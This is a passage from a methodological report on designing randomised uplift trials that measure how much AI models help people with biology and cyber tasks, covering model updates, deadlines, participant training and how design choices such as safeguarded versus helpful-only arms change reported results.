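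If a trial is meant to inform a decision about releasing one model, the treatment arm should have that model plus whatever AI the control arm has. If it is meant to show what AI as a whole can do for people, it makes sense to give the treatment arm several of the best models. Hong and colleagues chose models from three companies based on their scores on biology benchmarks and blocked all others, so that the quality of help available to participants wouldn't vary too much.

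### Models that change during a trial

The longer a trial lasts, the more likely it is that the models will change before it ends. In the Active Site trial, which ran for 39 days, participants could use GPT-5 only from day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 only from day 35. Zhang and colleagues also added Claude Opus 4 partway through their study.

The comparison with the control arm is still fair after these additions, as long as everyone in the treatment arm gets the new model at the same time, but the additions change what the trial measures. The Active Site result is the effect of the best models available over one summer, not of any fixed set of models. The additions also make it harder to compare tasks. The RNA measurement task didn't open until session 23, so people had GPT-5 for most of the time they could spend on it, but for less than a third of the whole trial. If AI had helped much more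 with that task than with cell culture, the newer models could have been part of the reason.

Developers may also change a model without announcing it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed during a cybersecurity study that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, even though its name was the same. The study team could no longer get the earlier version.

If such a change goes unnoticed, the trial can produce an uplift estimate that is wrong for both versions. In the hypothetical trial, suppose that half the treatment arm finishes while the model answers everything, and 20% of them succeed. The developer then adds safeguards, and 13% of the other half succeed. The treatment arm's overall success rate is 16.5%, so the measured uplift is 6.5 points, although it was 10 points before the change and 3 after. An update that reaches some participants before others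 is worse, because people in the same arm then have different versions at the same time.

The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep a fixed copy of the model, or snapshot, available to the researchers until the trial ends. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee this access and provide version labels that cover the whole system, not just the model. A new classifier or a change to the developer's hidden instructions can alter the answers even if the model stays the same. Researchers who can't get a snapshot can send the system the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers. They should also record the date and version of every conversation and run all the arms over the same dates, to compare results before and after a change. An open-weight model that researchers run on their own computers avoids the problem, since nobody else can update it.

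A fixed copy is best when the trial will inform a decision about one model, even if newer models come out before the results do. For a trial of what people can currently do with AI, it is reasonable to add new models as they appear. Researchers should set a rule for adding models before the trial starts. If they wait to see how the trial is going, they could add a stronger model when the effect looks small, or leave it out when the effect looks worryingly large.

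## Setting how long participants have

A long trial gives the model more time to change, but a short one can miss AI's effect altogether. If the deadline comes before anyone can finish, both arms score zero. If it comes very late, slow workers in the control arm catch up, and the final success rates don't show any gain in speed from AI.

### How a deadline changes uplift

Suppose that people without AI succeed at a steady rate of 1% an hour. Anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already spent. With AI, the rate is 2% an hour. The share of people who have succeeded after t hours at a rate r is

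**share succeeded = 1 − e^(−rt)**

where e is about 2.718. In this model AI always doubles the speed of success, yet the measured uplift depends heavily on the deadline. The last column gives the approximate number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Deadline | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
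| 5 hours | 4.9% | 9.5% | 1.95 | 4.6 points | 480 |
| 50 hours | 39% | 63% | 1.61 | 24 points | 65 |
| 200 hours | 86% | 98% | 1.14 | 12 points | 77 |

The ratio starts near 2 and falls towards 1. The difference rises to a peak of 25 points at about 69 hours, when half the control arm has succeeded, and then shrinks. AI therefore helps most in the five-hour trial if judged by the ratio, but least if judged by the difference. The five-hour trial also needs about seven times as many people as the 50-hour one.

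Real tasks differ from this model in several ways. For example, many have a minimum duration, because cells take days to grow no matter what advice a person has. If the first 40 hours of a task were unavoidable waiting, nobody in either arm would finish within five hours. After 50 hours, people would have had only ten useful hours, so 9.5% would have succeeded without AI and 18% with it, a difference of under 9 percentage points instead of 24.

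The control arm may also never catch up. Suppose only 40% of people could ever do the task with the web alone, but 60% could with AI. The gap would settle at 20 percentage points however long the trial ran. A long trial can therefore help separate two kinds of uplift. If the gap closes, AI mainly saved time, and if it stays open, AI let some people do what they otherwise couldn't.

### From one hour to eight weeks

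Published trials have used very different deadlines:

| Trial | Time allowed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's cyber study | One hour without AI, then one hour with it | Simulated network intrusion |
| Scale AI and SecureBio study | 1.5 hours for most multiple-choice questions, 4 to 6 hours for short-answer and coding tasks, 13 hours for the design exercise | Biology problems at a computer |
| Anthropic's protocol trials | 16 hours over three or four days | Written laboratory protocol |
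| Active Site trial | 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks | Hands-on laboratory work |

The longest totals overstate the time people had for any one problem. The 13 hours for the design exercise consisted of two hours to study a paper, one hour for the first part and two hours for each of the other five parts. At Active Site, the researchers released tasks in stages, which left participants about 44 days for cloning, 39 for virus production and 23 for RNA measurement.

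*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, helped 62 Meta employees break into simulated computer networks. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had other technical backgrounds. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge with web search but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and timed each phase.

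With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and took under two minutes less on each. None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice completed every phase of either challenge, so novices would have scored zero with and without AI if the study had counted only finished attacks.

Participants were not randomised to two arms. Everyone worked without AI first, so practice could have made the model look more useful than it was. Other problems that Wan and colleagues list could have made it look less useful. Some second sessions ran into scheduled meetings, which put people under more time pressure. Some participants were also reluctant to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted the observers to have a complete record. One answer reproduced in the paper took 37 seconds to generate. Twenty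 such answers would take about 12 minutes, a fifth of the session, but the wait would hardly matter in an eight-week trial.

Having half the participants start with AI would have spread the benefit of practice across both conditions, but the deadline would still have been too short. Wan and colleagues observe that the phases novices may have finished faster with AI would not have taken them much longer without it. With another hour, participants in the control condition might have caught up on those phases, while the harder phases might have shown a larger effect or none.

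### When people finished in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI completed cell culture about six days sooner on average, but found no clear difference in average time for the other tasks.

| Task | Days available | Average days, web alone | Average days, web and AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 53 | 14.5 | 11.3 | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.7) | 0.36 |
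| Cell culture | 53 | 39.3 | 33.3 | −6.0 (−11.1 to −1.0) | 0.02 |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) | 0.68 |
| Virus production | 39 | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 (−4.0 to 1.2) | 0.29 |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 22.9 | 22.1 | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.3) | 0.18 |
| All three core tasks | 53 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 0.1 (−1.3 to 1.5) | 0.88 |

These averages count a person who never succeeded as having taken all the days available. The six-day gain in cell culture therefore reflects both that people with AI finished sooner and that more of them finished at all, so it doesn't mean that successful people worked six days faster. Half the treatment arm had succeeded by day 31 and half the control arm by day 45, but the control figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from day 35 to beyond the end of the trial.

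The average times for cloning, virus production and the core sequence are poor measures of speed. So few participants succeeded that both arms' averages are close to the maximum, and even a large speedup among those who did would barely change them.

Pipetting is a better example of a control arm catching up. Half the treatment arm passed within about two days, and half the control arm within three. People with AI typically needed five attempts, compared with eight for those without it. By the end of the trial, 82% had passed with AI and 78% without it. A log-rank test, which compares how quickly the two arms succeed over the whole period, favoured AI (one-sided P = 0.016). The average in the table shows no clear gain, probably because it depends heavily on the minority who took weeks or never passed.

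Another weakness of the timing results for single tasks is that people could work on several tasks at once. Someone might finish cloning late because they had spent their time on cell culture. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to completion as a rough measure of overall efficiency, not of speed on a particular task.

When a study has a fixed end date, participants who finish one task sooner also have more time for the next. When half the treatment arm had finished cell culture, 22 days remained, compared with eight when half the control arm had. Because virus production depended on progress with cell culture, the treatment arm's faster start could have led more of its participants to complete virus production. That advantage might have faded if the study had run a few months longer.

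Participants who start sooner do not always make more progress. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. A trial that timed only the first request would have found a benefit that did not extend to the next step.

### What interim answers show

Researchers can also track progress by asking participants for interim answers. Zhang and colleagues did this every half hour, partly to find out when AI stops providing further benefit. On most benchmarks, scores with AI improved over time while control scores stayed largely flat, so extra time tended to widen the gap.

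That pattern could mean that the control group was making slow progress, as in the first hours of the steady-rate model, or that it was stuck. Only a session much longer than an hour and a half could show whether people would eventually have found the answers on the web.

The results don't show a general point at which AI stopped helping. The main exception to the upward trend was the design exercise, where scores with AI fell slightly over time. Longer use of AI may have misled people, but everyone did the exercise's six parts in order, so the later scores also came from different problems. Half-hourly answers are also a coarse measure for tasks limited to 90 minutes, since they give at most three readings.

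Letting people stop early also means relying on them to notice when they are no longer making progress, and participants in the study judged their own work poorly. Those who reported 100% confidence scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. Some may have stopped with a wrong answer that they could have corrected in the remaining time.

If people in one arm stop sooner, the two arms differ in working time as well as in access to AI. Researchers can avoid this by keeping everyone until the deadline, though some people may get bored. If they allow early stopping, they should record when each person stopped and carry that person's last answer forward to later checkpoints. If they averaged only the people still working, the average would change as the most confident left, even if nobody's answer improved.

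### Choosing a deadline

The deadline should reflect the time the person of concern would have. Someone who works ten hours a week for six months has 260 hours, well over the Active Site total of about four weeks of full-time work. An hour may be enough to test whether AI speeds up one step of a computer intrusion, but not to measure what a patient attacker could achieve in a month.

Many attackers have no fixed deadline. They continue until they succeed, give up or get caught, and for them speed matters even if they could eventually succeed without AI. Suppose that people in the steady-rate model also have a 1% chance an hour of giving up or being stopped. Their overall chance of success is then

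**success rate ÷ (success rate + stopping rate)**

The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, without AI and 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%, with AI. AI adds 17 percentage points because it leaves less time for something to go wrong. A 500-hour trial in a safe laboratory, where nobody gave up or got caught, would show almost no difference in final success, but researchers could recover the effect from the finishing times.

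To check whether a proposed deadline is workable, researchers should run a pilot under the control condition, let it continue past that deadline and record when each person finishes. In the steady-rate model, if AI makes people 1.5 to 3 times as fast, the difference in success rates is largest when roughly half the control arm has finished (42% to 56%). If the threat allows a range of deadlines, one near that point is a good choice. If nobody in the pilot finishes, researchers need a longer trial, a shorter task or a way to measure partial progress.

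Pilots need more people than a designer might expect. If 8 of 20 people finish, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from about 22% to 61%. Active Site's pilot estimate for cloning without AI was more than three times the rate in the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants.

The order of the tasks also matters, since participants can spend the whole trial stuck on an early one. On the second day of the Active Site trial, after few people had passed the pipetting test, the researchers added an easier standard that let people move on. Anyone who hadn't met it by day ten could move on anyway.

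Whatever the deadline, researchers should record when each success happens. In the 200-hour example, comparing final success rates requires about 77 people in each arm, while comparing finishing times requires about 35, because the final rate doesn't distinguish a success in hour 20 from one in hour 190. Recording the times also lets readers estimate the uplift for shorter deadlines. These estimates are approximate because people who know they have eight weeks may not hurry on the first day.

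Intermediate milestones show how far participants got if they didn't finish. In Active Site's trial, 18.2% of the treatment arm reached the milestone for RNA measurement, compared with 9.2% of the control arm, a gap that could be due to chance (P = 0.08). Final success rates were closer, at 10% and 7%. This task had the shortest time limit, so some of the extra participants who reached the milestone in the treatment arm might have succeeded with more time, but the trial can't show this.

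Researchers need to choose milestones that everyone who succeeds must pass. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 18% of the treatment arm succeeded at virus production, but only 13% reached the milestone. The researchers had measured success and the milestone differently. They had also lowered the threshold for success after the trial, before they knew who had AI, because they had supplied too little material for the original target. A pilot with the same supplies could have revealed the shortage.

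### The cost of a longer trial

Longer trials are often more realistic, but they give the control arm more chances to use AI and developers more chances to update the model, and participants are more likely to leave. At Active Site, about a sixth of participants left early or missed too many sessions, despite hourly pay and a completion bonus. Counting such people as failures makes uplift look smaller. If 16% of each arm left at random, true success rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 8.4% and 16.8%. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would fall from 10 points to 8.4. If more people left one arm than the other, the ratio would be wrong too.

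A long trial may also finish too late for the decision it was meant to inform. METR estimates that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, which is too short for an eight-week trial of the finished model. A company could run a short trial of selected steps before release and a longer one afterwards. But releasing weights is irreversible, so in that case the longer trial has to finish before the release.

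METR also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe how they perform as new models come out. This would reduce the delay in setting up each study while still giving each person weeks to work. Researchers would have to keep recruiting for the control arm too. They would also have to give every group the same deadline, or a newer model could appear more helpful only because its users had more time.

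Readers can't compare trials without knowing how long participants had. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues often found this detail missing from developers' reports. A useful report gives the number of working hours, the calendar period over which participants could spread them, the time limit for each task and the rule for stopping early.

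## Preparing participants to use AI

Extra time helps participants only if they get useful advice. Someone who uploads a photograph of the failed experiment, lists what they have already tried and asks the model to check its reply can get much better advice than someone who asks the same model a vague question and follows the first answer. The result of an uplift trial therefore depends on how well participants use AI as well as on which model they have.

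### Access, use and skill

Researchers can give the treatment arm access to a model and let people decide whether to use it. They can also encourage people to use it, or teach them to use it well. With access alone, the experiment measures the effect of making a model available, and the results include people who ignore it. Encouragement mainly affects how many people use the model and how often, while training is meant to improve what they get from each use.

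Uplift can be low because participants use the model too little or because they use it unskillfully, and these problems need different remedies. Suppose 9% of untrained people succeed with the web alone and 13% succeed when they also have a model. The model may have raised everyone's chance of success by 4 percentage points, or it may have raised it by 8 points for half of them while the other half never opened it. The success rates are the same in both cases, but researchers could distinguish them using usage logs. In the second case, encouraging people to use the model could double the uplift without any training, if those who ignored it would gain as much from it as the others did.

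In a misuse trial, the effect of using a model usually matters more than the effect of having access to it, because someone who plans an attack with AI's help will use the model. It is therefore reasonable to encourage participants to use AI, but not to require it for every step, since an attacker could watch a video instead whenever that worked better.

Zhang and colleagues encouraged their treatment group to use AI. They advised people to use Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, sparingly and limited it to one request an hour. Hong and colleagues let people in the Active Site trial decide how much to use AI, and their totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). That trial's intention-to-treat results for the AI arm include two people who left within 48 hours without opening a model.

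### What a course does to the result

Suppose that the hypothetical trial's success rates, 10% in the control arm and 20% in the AI arm, were achieved after everyone took a course in using AI. Without the course, the rates would be 9% and 13%. The course helps the control arm slightly because some of the lessons, such as how to break a problem into parts and check doubtful claims, also apply to web searches.

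| Who takes the course | Success with the web alone | Success with the web and the model | Uplift | Risk ratio | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 200 |
| Nobody | 9% | 13% | 4 points | 1.4 | 960 |
| Only the treatment arm | 9% | 20% | 11 points | 2.2 | 160 |

The last column again assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training only the treatment arm produces the largest effect and needs the fewest people, but that 11-point effect combines the effects of the course and the model. The course adds 1 point without the model, the model adds 4 without the course, and the other 6 appear only when people have both. A developer who credited the model with all 11 points would overstate its effect by 1 point for already skilled people and by 7 for unskilled people.

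The choice between 10 points and 4 depends on who might misuse the model and when. If a third of these people use AI as well as the trained group does, and the rest use it like the untrained group, the expected uplift is

**1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6 points**

That share will probably grow with practice, so the result for trained users matters more when a decision is irreversible.

A trial with four arms, covering every combination of course and model, would measure both kinds of uplift and the difference between them, but it would need about 970 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point difference. A trial comparing only trained and untrained people who have the model (20% and 13%) would need two arms of about 440 people each.

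### Ways to handle differences in skill

| Approach | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit by skill | Measures uplift for people at a chosen level | Skilled AI users may differ from other people in other ways |
| Stratify by experience | Balances skill between the arms | Doesn't make anyone more skilled |
| Train everyone before assignment | Raises skill in both arms equally | Teaches control participants to use a tool they are then forbidden to use |
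| Train only the treatment arm | Saves training time | Mixes the effect of the course with that of the model |
| Supply ready-made prompts and tools | Gives everyone with AI a similar minimum of help | Prompts may contain an expert's knowledge of the task |

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested recruiting by skill, stratifying, giving participants introductory training and adjusting for skill in the analysis.

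Studies can recruit participants by their skill in the field or their skill with AI. A novice in biology may be very good with AI, as some participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study probably were, since they had experience testing models or writing prompts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, selects by skill in the field and concerns people less skilled than expert researchers in offensive security. A report should describe both skills, because "novice" usually refers only to skill in the field.

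To stratify, researchers group people by experience and then randomly assign them within each group. This matters most in small trials. If 10 of 20 participants are practised AI users and researchers randomly split the 20 into two equal arms without stratifying, there is about an 18% chance that one arm will get at least seven of them. Stratifying prevents this imbalance. Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial and, for practical reasons, stratified only by morning or afternoon session. Their two arms still gave almost the same average ratings for how useful and easy to use they found AI (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5).

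Researchers who prefer to adjust for skill afterwards should use a measure taken before assignment, ideally a short practical test, because people may misjudge their own ability. They shouldn't adjust for how well people prompted the model during the trial. Access to the model may have improved their prompting, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

Training everyone before assignment is usually the best way to raise participants' skill with AI without favouring one arm. The main risk is contamination, because control participants who have just learned what AI can do have more reason to use a chatbot at home. Researchers can avoid this by teaching only the treatment arm to use AI and giving the control arm an equally long course in web search. The result then includes the difference between the courses as well as the difference in tools.

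Ready-made prompts help people who don't know what to ask. But if an expert writes a prompt that lists the six things most likely to go wrong, the list would be useful even without a model. The control arm should get the same list. Otherwise, some of the measured uplift will come from the expert's knowledge rather than the AI.

### How people used AI in the Active Site trial

The four-hour course at Active Site covered prompting, tools for reading images and documents, and ways to deal with invented answers. Participants practised on general exercises, some loosely related to biology, but none based on the trial's tasks. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

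People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet 40% of them never uploaded an image. The 40% is based only on uploads to OpenAI and Google models, because the Claude records didn't include uploaded files, so the true share may be lower. It is still surprisingly high for people who had practised with image tools and then spent weeks trying to judge cell health by eye.

Hong and colleagues checked whether several traits and habits predicted success in cell culture, the only later task with enough successes for this analysis. The table gives odds ratios for a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical participant is from the average. A ratio above 1 means people with more of the trait had higher odds of success.

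| Trait or habit | Control arm (95% confidence interval) | AI arm (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier biology experience | 1.21 (0.75 to 1.95) | 0.82 (0.50 to 1.36) |
| Earlier AI experience, self-reported | 1.35 (0.84 to 2.17) | 0.78 (0.46 to 1.31) |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.95 (1.11 to 3.44) | 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62) |
| Tokens used per session | Not applicable | 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73) |
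| Images uploaded | Not applicable | 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) |

Experience with AI predicted success less strongly in the AI arm than in the control arm, though the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). We would expect the opposite if experience made the models more useful. The course may have helped beginners catch up, or participants may have misjudged their experience. Biology experience didn't clearly change how much participants benefited from AI either. Reasoning ability was the only clear predictor of success, and it mattered about equally in both arms. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, so the result leaves out most of those who had quit.

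People who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between how much people use AI and how well they do. But the interval for token use is wide, ranging from a nearly 30% decrease in the odds of success to almost a threefold increase. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which can hide a real benefit from using AI.

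Over the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that using AI well may take more skill than participants gained from the course and practice, and that future trials could include stronger and more frequent training. That is plausible, but their data can't show whether more training would have raised the success rate.

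### When models do better alone

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who could use them.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

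The first two scores for models alone appear to come from the best single model on each test. Novices could not have known in advance which model that would be, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Still, the large gap on the molecular biology test suggests that they missed much of the help available to them.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that some participants relied on the models too little. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify its answers, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking improves participants' scores only if they correct wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. A novice who rejects 20 of the right answers and corrects 3 of the wrong ones scores 33, whereas copying every answer would score 50.

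For tests like these, researchers could therefore raise uplift considerably with one sentence telling participants to submit the model's answer unless they find a specific error. The same advice could be harmful in a laboratory, where following a wrong answer may waste a week of work. It would also fail on questions that the models usually get wrong.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI beat the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something when questions are less structured. However, they cut this test short because some participants had found its questions online, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on the models.

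Researchers should run the model alone on the same task whenever the task can be done on a computer, since this costs little compared with recruiting people. If the model alone does much better than people using it, training participants could raise uplift. If both do badly, the model probably lacks the ability, and better prompting may not help much.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the web alone and five to use the web and ChatGPT o1. Over about three days, each person tried to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it. Anyone who failed could try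 a second time.

The researchers encouraged the people with ChatGPT to use its "deep research" mode. An expert also offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck. The expert could help them write another prompt but couldn't tell them the next step outright.

| Outcome | Web alone | Web and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished every step on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished every step within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
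| Final test detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are consistent with uplift but provide very little evidence for it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would arise by chance about 26% of the time.

The expert's help also changed what the pilot measured. Uplift is limited when people can't get useful answers from a model, and helping them write better prompts removes that limit. The expert's help may have made the task too easy for people without AI, too. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't treat the control group's high success rate as what novices would achieve unaided. In a larger trial, researchers could record each person's result just before an expert steps in, and analyse the later results separately.

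The pilot was more informative about how people use AI. In an earlier version, volunteers talked to a model that could see and hear them. Many found this distracting and went back to text. The model also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version with deep research seemed to solve these problems, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A short course could teach users to ask for brief answers, but it couldn't stop a model from describing parts that don't exist.

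Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use AI instead of aiming for statistical significance. Close observation is a good way to find out what to teach participants or change in the interface. But a developer deciding how strongly to protect a model also needs to know the size of the effect, which a study with ten participants can't provide.

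### Where the cloning task went wrong

The cloning task in the Active Site trial had a planning stage and a practical stage. In the planning stage, which could be done entirely at a computer, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. In the practical stage, they had to join the pieces in the laboratory. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as though most people had a good plan but lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

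In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found that this count was misleading because many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The researchers therefore read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
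| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that couldn't have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but didn't complete it. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had been given workable ones and succeeded at the same rate, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, and its success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%.

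That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure. Counting only the last attempt can also misclassify failures. Someone who started with the right pieces, made a practical mistake, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to the wrong pieces would be counted as having failed at planning. Someone who spent weeks on a bad plan and corrected it just before the trial ended would be counted as having failed at the practical stage.

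### Users, models or hands-on skill

The conversations with the models help explain the bad plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made mistakes that 2026 models avoid, and that they handled poor prompts much worse.

When participants get little help from AI, it is hard to blame either the users or the models alone. A vague prompt does little damage if the model can work out what the person needs or ask for the missing details, but it can produce a useless plan from a weaker model. How much skill a user needs therefore depends on the model, and a course that made a large difference in 2025 might make a small one now. As models improve, untrained people may get more help even if they don't learn to write better prompts.

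Researchers could separate these causes further without recruiting more participants. An expert could rewrite the participants' original prompts, and researchers could send both versions to the old and new models. Training participants would probably have helped in 2025 if the rewritten prompts fixed the old models' advice, but probably not much if the old models still gave wrong answers. This test would measure only the quality of the advice. It wouldn't show how a better first answer would have changed the rest of the conversation, or how participants would have acted on it.

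Lack of hands-on skill still matters, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan didn't succeed. How lasting a barrier this is depends on which skills they lacked. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on SecureBio scientists' laboratory experience to separate basic skills from expert judgement. It estimates that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. These estimates are based on experience rather than measurement. If they are about right, the Active Site participants, who had the equivalent of four full-time weeks and no teacher, were still learning the basics when the trial ended. Some of their failures would then reflect a lack of practice that a persistent person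 could make up.

The reanalysis can't show whether AI made planning better or worse, because its counts cover only the AI arm. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task, but nobody knows from these counts how many had a workable plan. Very different explanations would fit:

| Control participants with a workable plan (invented) | Share of them who succeeded | What this would suggest about AI |
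|---|---|---|
| 20 of 76 | 70% | It helped people plan, but those with workable plans completed them less often |
| 29 of 76 | 48% | It made almost no difference to planning |
| 45 of 76 | 31% | It made planning worse |

Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates, but this is weak evidence for the middle row because the same measure proved misleading in the AI arm. To settle the question, researchers would have to check the control arm's notebooks by the same rules, preferably without knowing which arm each notebook came from. They could then compare how many people in each arm had a workable plan and keep the benefit of random assignment. They would lose that benefit if they compared only how well those people did in the laboratory, because AI may have changed which people had a workable plan.

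## Combining the choices and judging a reported result

Two teams could test the same model carefully and report very different uplifts. Suppose both run the hypothetical trial and teach everyone to use AI. One team makes a wide comparison, in which the control arm works from memory and the treatment arm has the web and a helpful-only version of the new model. The success rates are 2% and 20%, an uplift of 18 points. The other team makes a narrow comparison, in which both arms have the web and an existing open-weight model, and the treatment arm also has the new model with its safeguards on. The success rates are 16% and 17%, an uplift of 1 point.

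Four steps make up the 18 points:

| Step | Success rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| People get the web | 2% to 10% | 8 |
| They also get the open-weight model | 10% to 16% | 6 |
| They also get the new model with safeguards | 16% to 17% | 1 |
| The new model loses its safeguards | 17% to 20% | 3 |

The new model accounts for 4 of the 18 points, and 3 of those appear only if its safeguards fail. Without misreporting any numbers, a developer could choose the narrow comparison to get a reassuring result, or a critic could choose the wide one to get an alarming result.

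The narrow result would also be almost impossible to confirm. A trial would need about 21,600 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, compared with 45 in each arm for the 18-point difference.

### How one choice changes the effect of another

A reader might hope to convert one result into the other by subtracting a standard amount for each choice. That doesn't work, because the effect of one choice depends on the others:

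| Other tools in both arms | Without the new model | With the safeguarded model | With the helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| The web and an open-weight model | 16% | 17% | 20% |

Removing the safeguards adds 7 points of uplift (from 3 to 10) if both arms otherwise have only the web. It adds only 3 points (from 1 to 4) if both arms also have the open-weight model, because that model already answers many of the requests that the safeguarded model refuses. Giving both arms the open-weight model therefore lowers the uplift from the helpful-only version by 6 points, but the uplift from the safeguarded version by only 2.

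Other choices probably interact too. Over eight weeks, untrained people have time to learn how to use a model, so a course may matter less than it would in a one-hour test.

### Designs that separate the effects

The most direct remedy is to add arms, but each added arm leaves fewer people in the others. With 150 people and a control success rate of 10%, a trial with two equal arms has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 27%. For the same chance of detection, the rate would have to reach about 32% with three arms and about 36% with four.

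The most useful arm to add first depends on the decision the experiment will inform. For a release with safeguards, it is a helpful-only arm, because the safeguards may fail. For a release of weights, it is a control arm with the best open-weight model already available. A developer deciding when to start building safeguards should add an arm with one fixed open-weight model and repeat it in every trial, so that results can be compared across trials. For a forecast of the effect of a safeguard failure, the most useful addition is an arm with the safeguarded model.

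Researchers can also cross two choices, so that every combination has its own arm. Suppose they cross the model version with training, and 11% of untrained people succeed with the safeguarded model:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | 11% | 13% |
| Helpful-only model | 13% | 20% |

The safeguards remove 7 points from trained people but only 2 from untrained people, who gain little from the model even without safeguards. A trial of only untrained people would therefore greatly understate the safeguards' effect on trained people.

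Crossing measures average effects efficiently because everyone contributes to both comparisons. Detecting the safeguards' average effect of 4.5 points would take about 470 people in each of the four arms. Detecting the 5-point difference between their effects on trained and untrained people would take about 1,520 per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. That holds if the two are equally large, but an interaction half as large as the main effect would take 16 times as many.

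### Switching people between conditions

A crossover trial needs fewer people than a trial with separate arms because everyone works both with and without AI. If people's results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about a quarter as many, so the hypothetical trial would need about 100 people instead of 400, though each person would do two tasks.

The risk is that people carry over what they learned. Suppose half the participants start with AI and half without it, practice adds 2 points to everyone's second task, and people who lose access to AI keep 4 of the 10 points it gave them:

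| | First task | Second task | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start without AI | 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| Start with AI | 20% | 16% | 4 points |

The average is 8 points, below the true uplift of 10, because carried-over learning lowers the estimate by half its size. Practice cancels out because it raises the AI score for half of the participants and the no-AI score for the other half. If everyone had started without AI, as in Meta's cyber study, the estimate would have been 12 points. Comparing only the first tasks gives the correct 10 but requires more participants.

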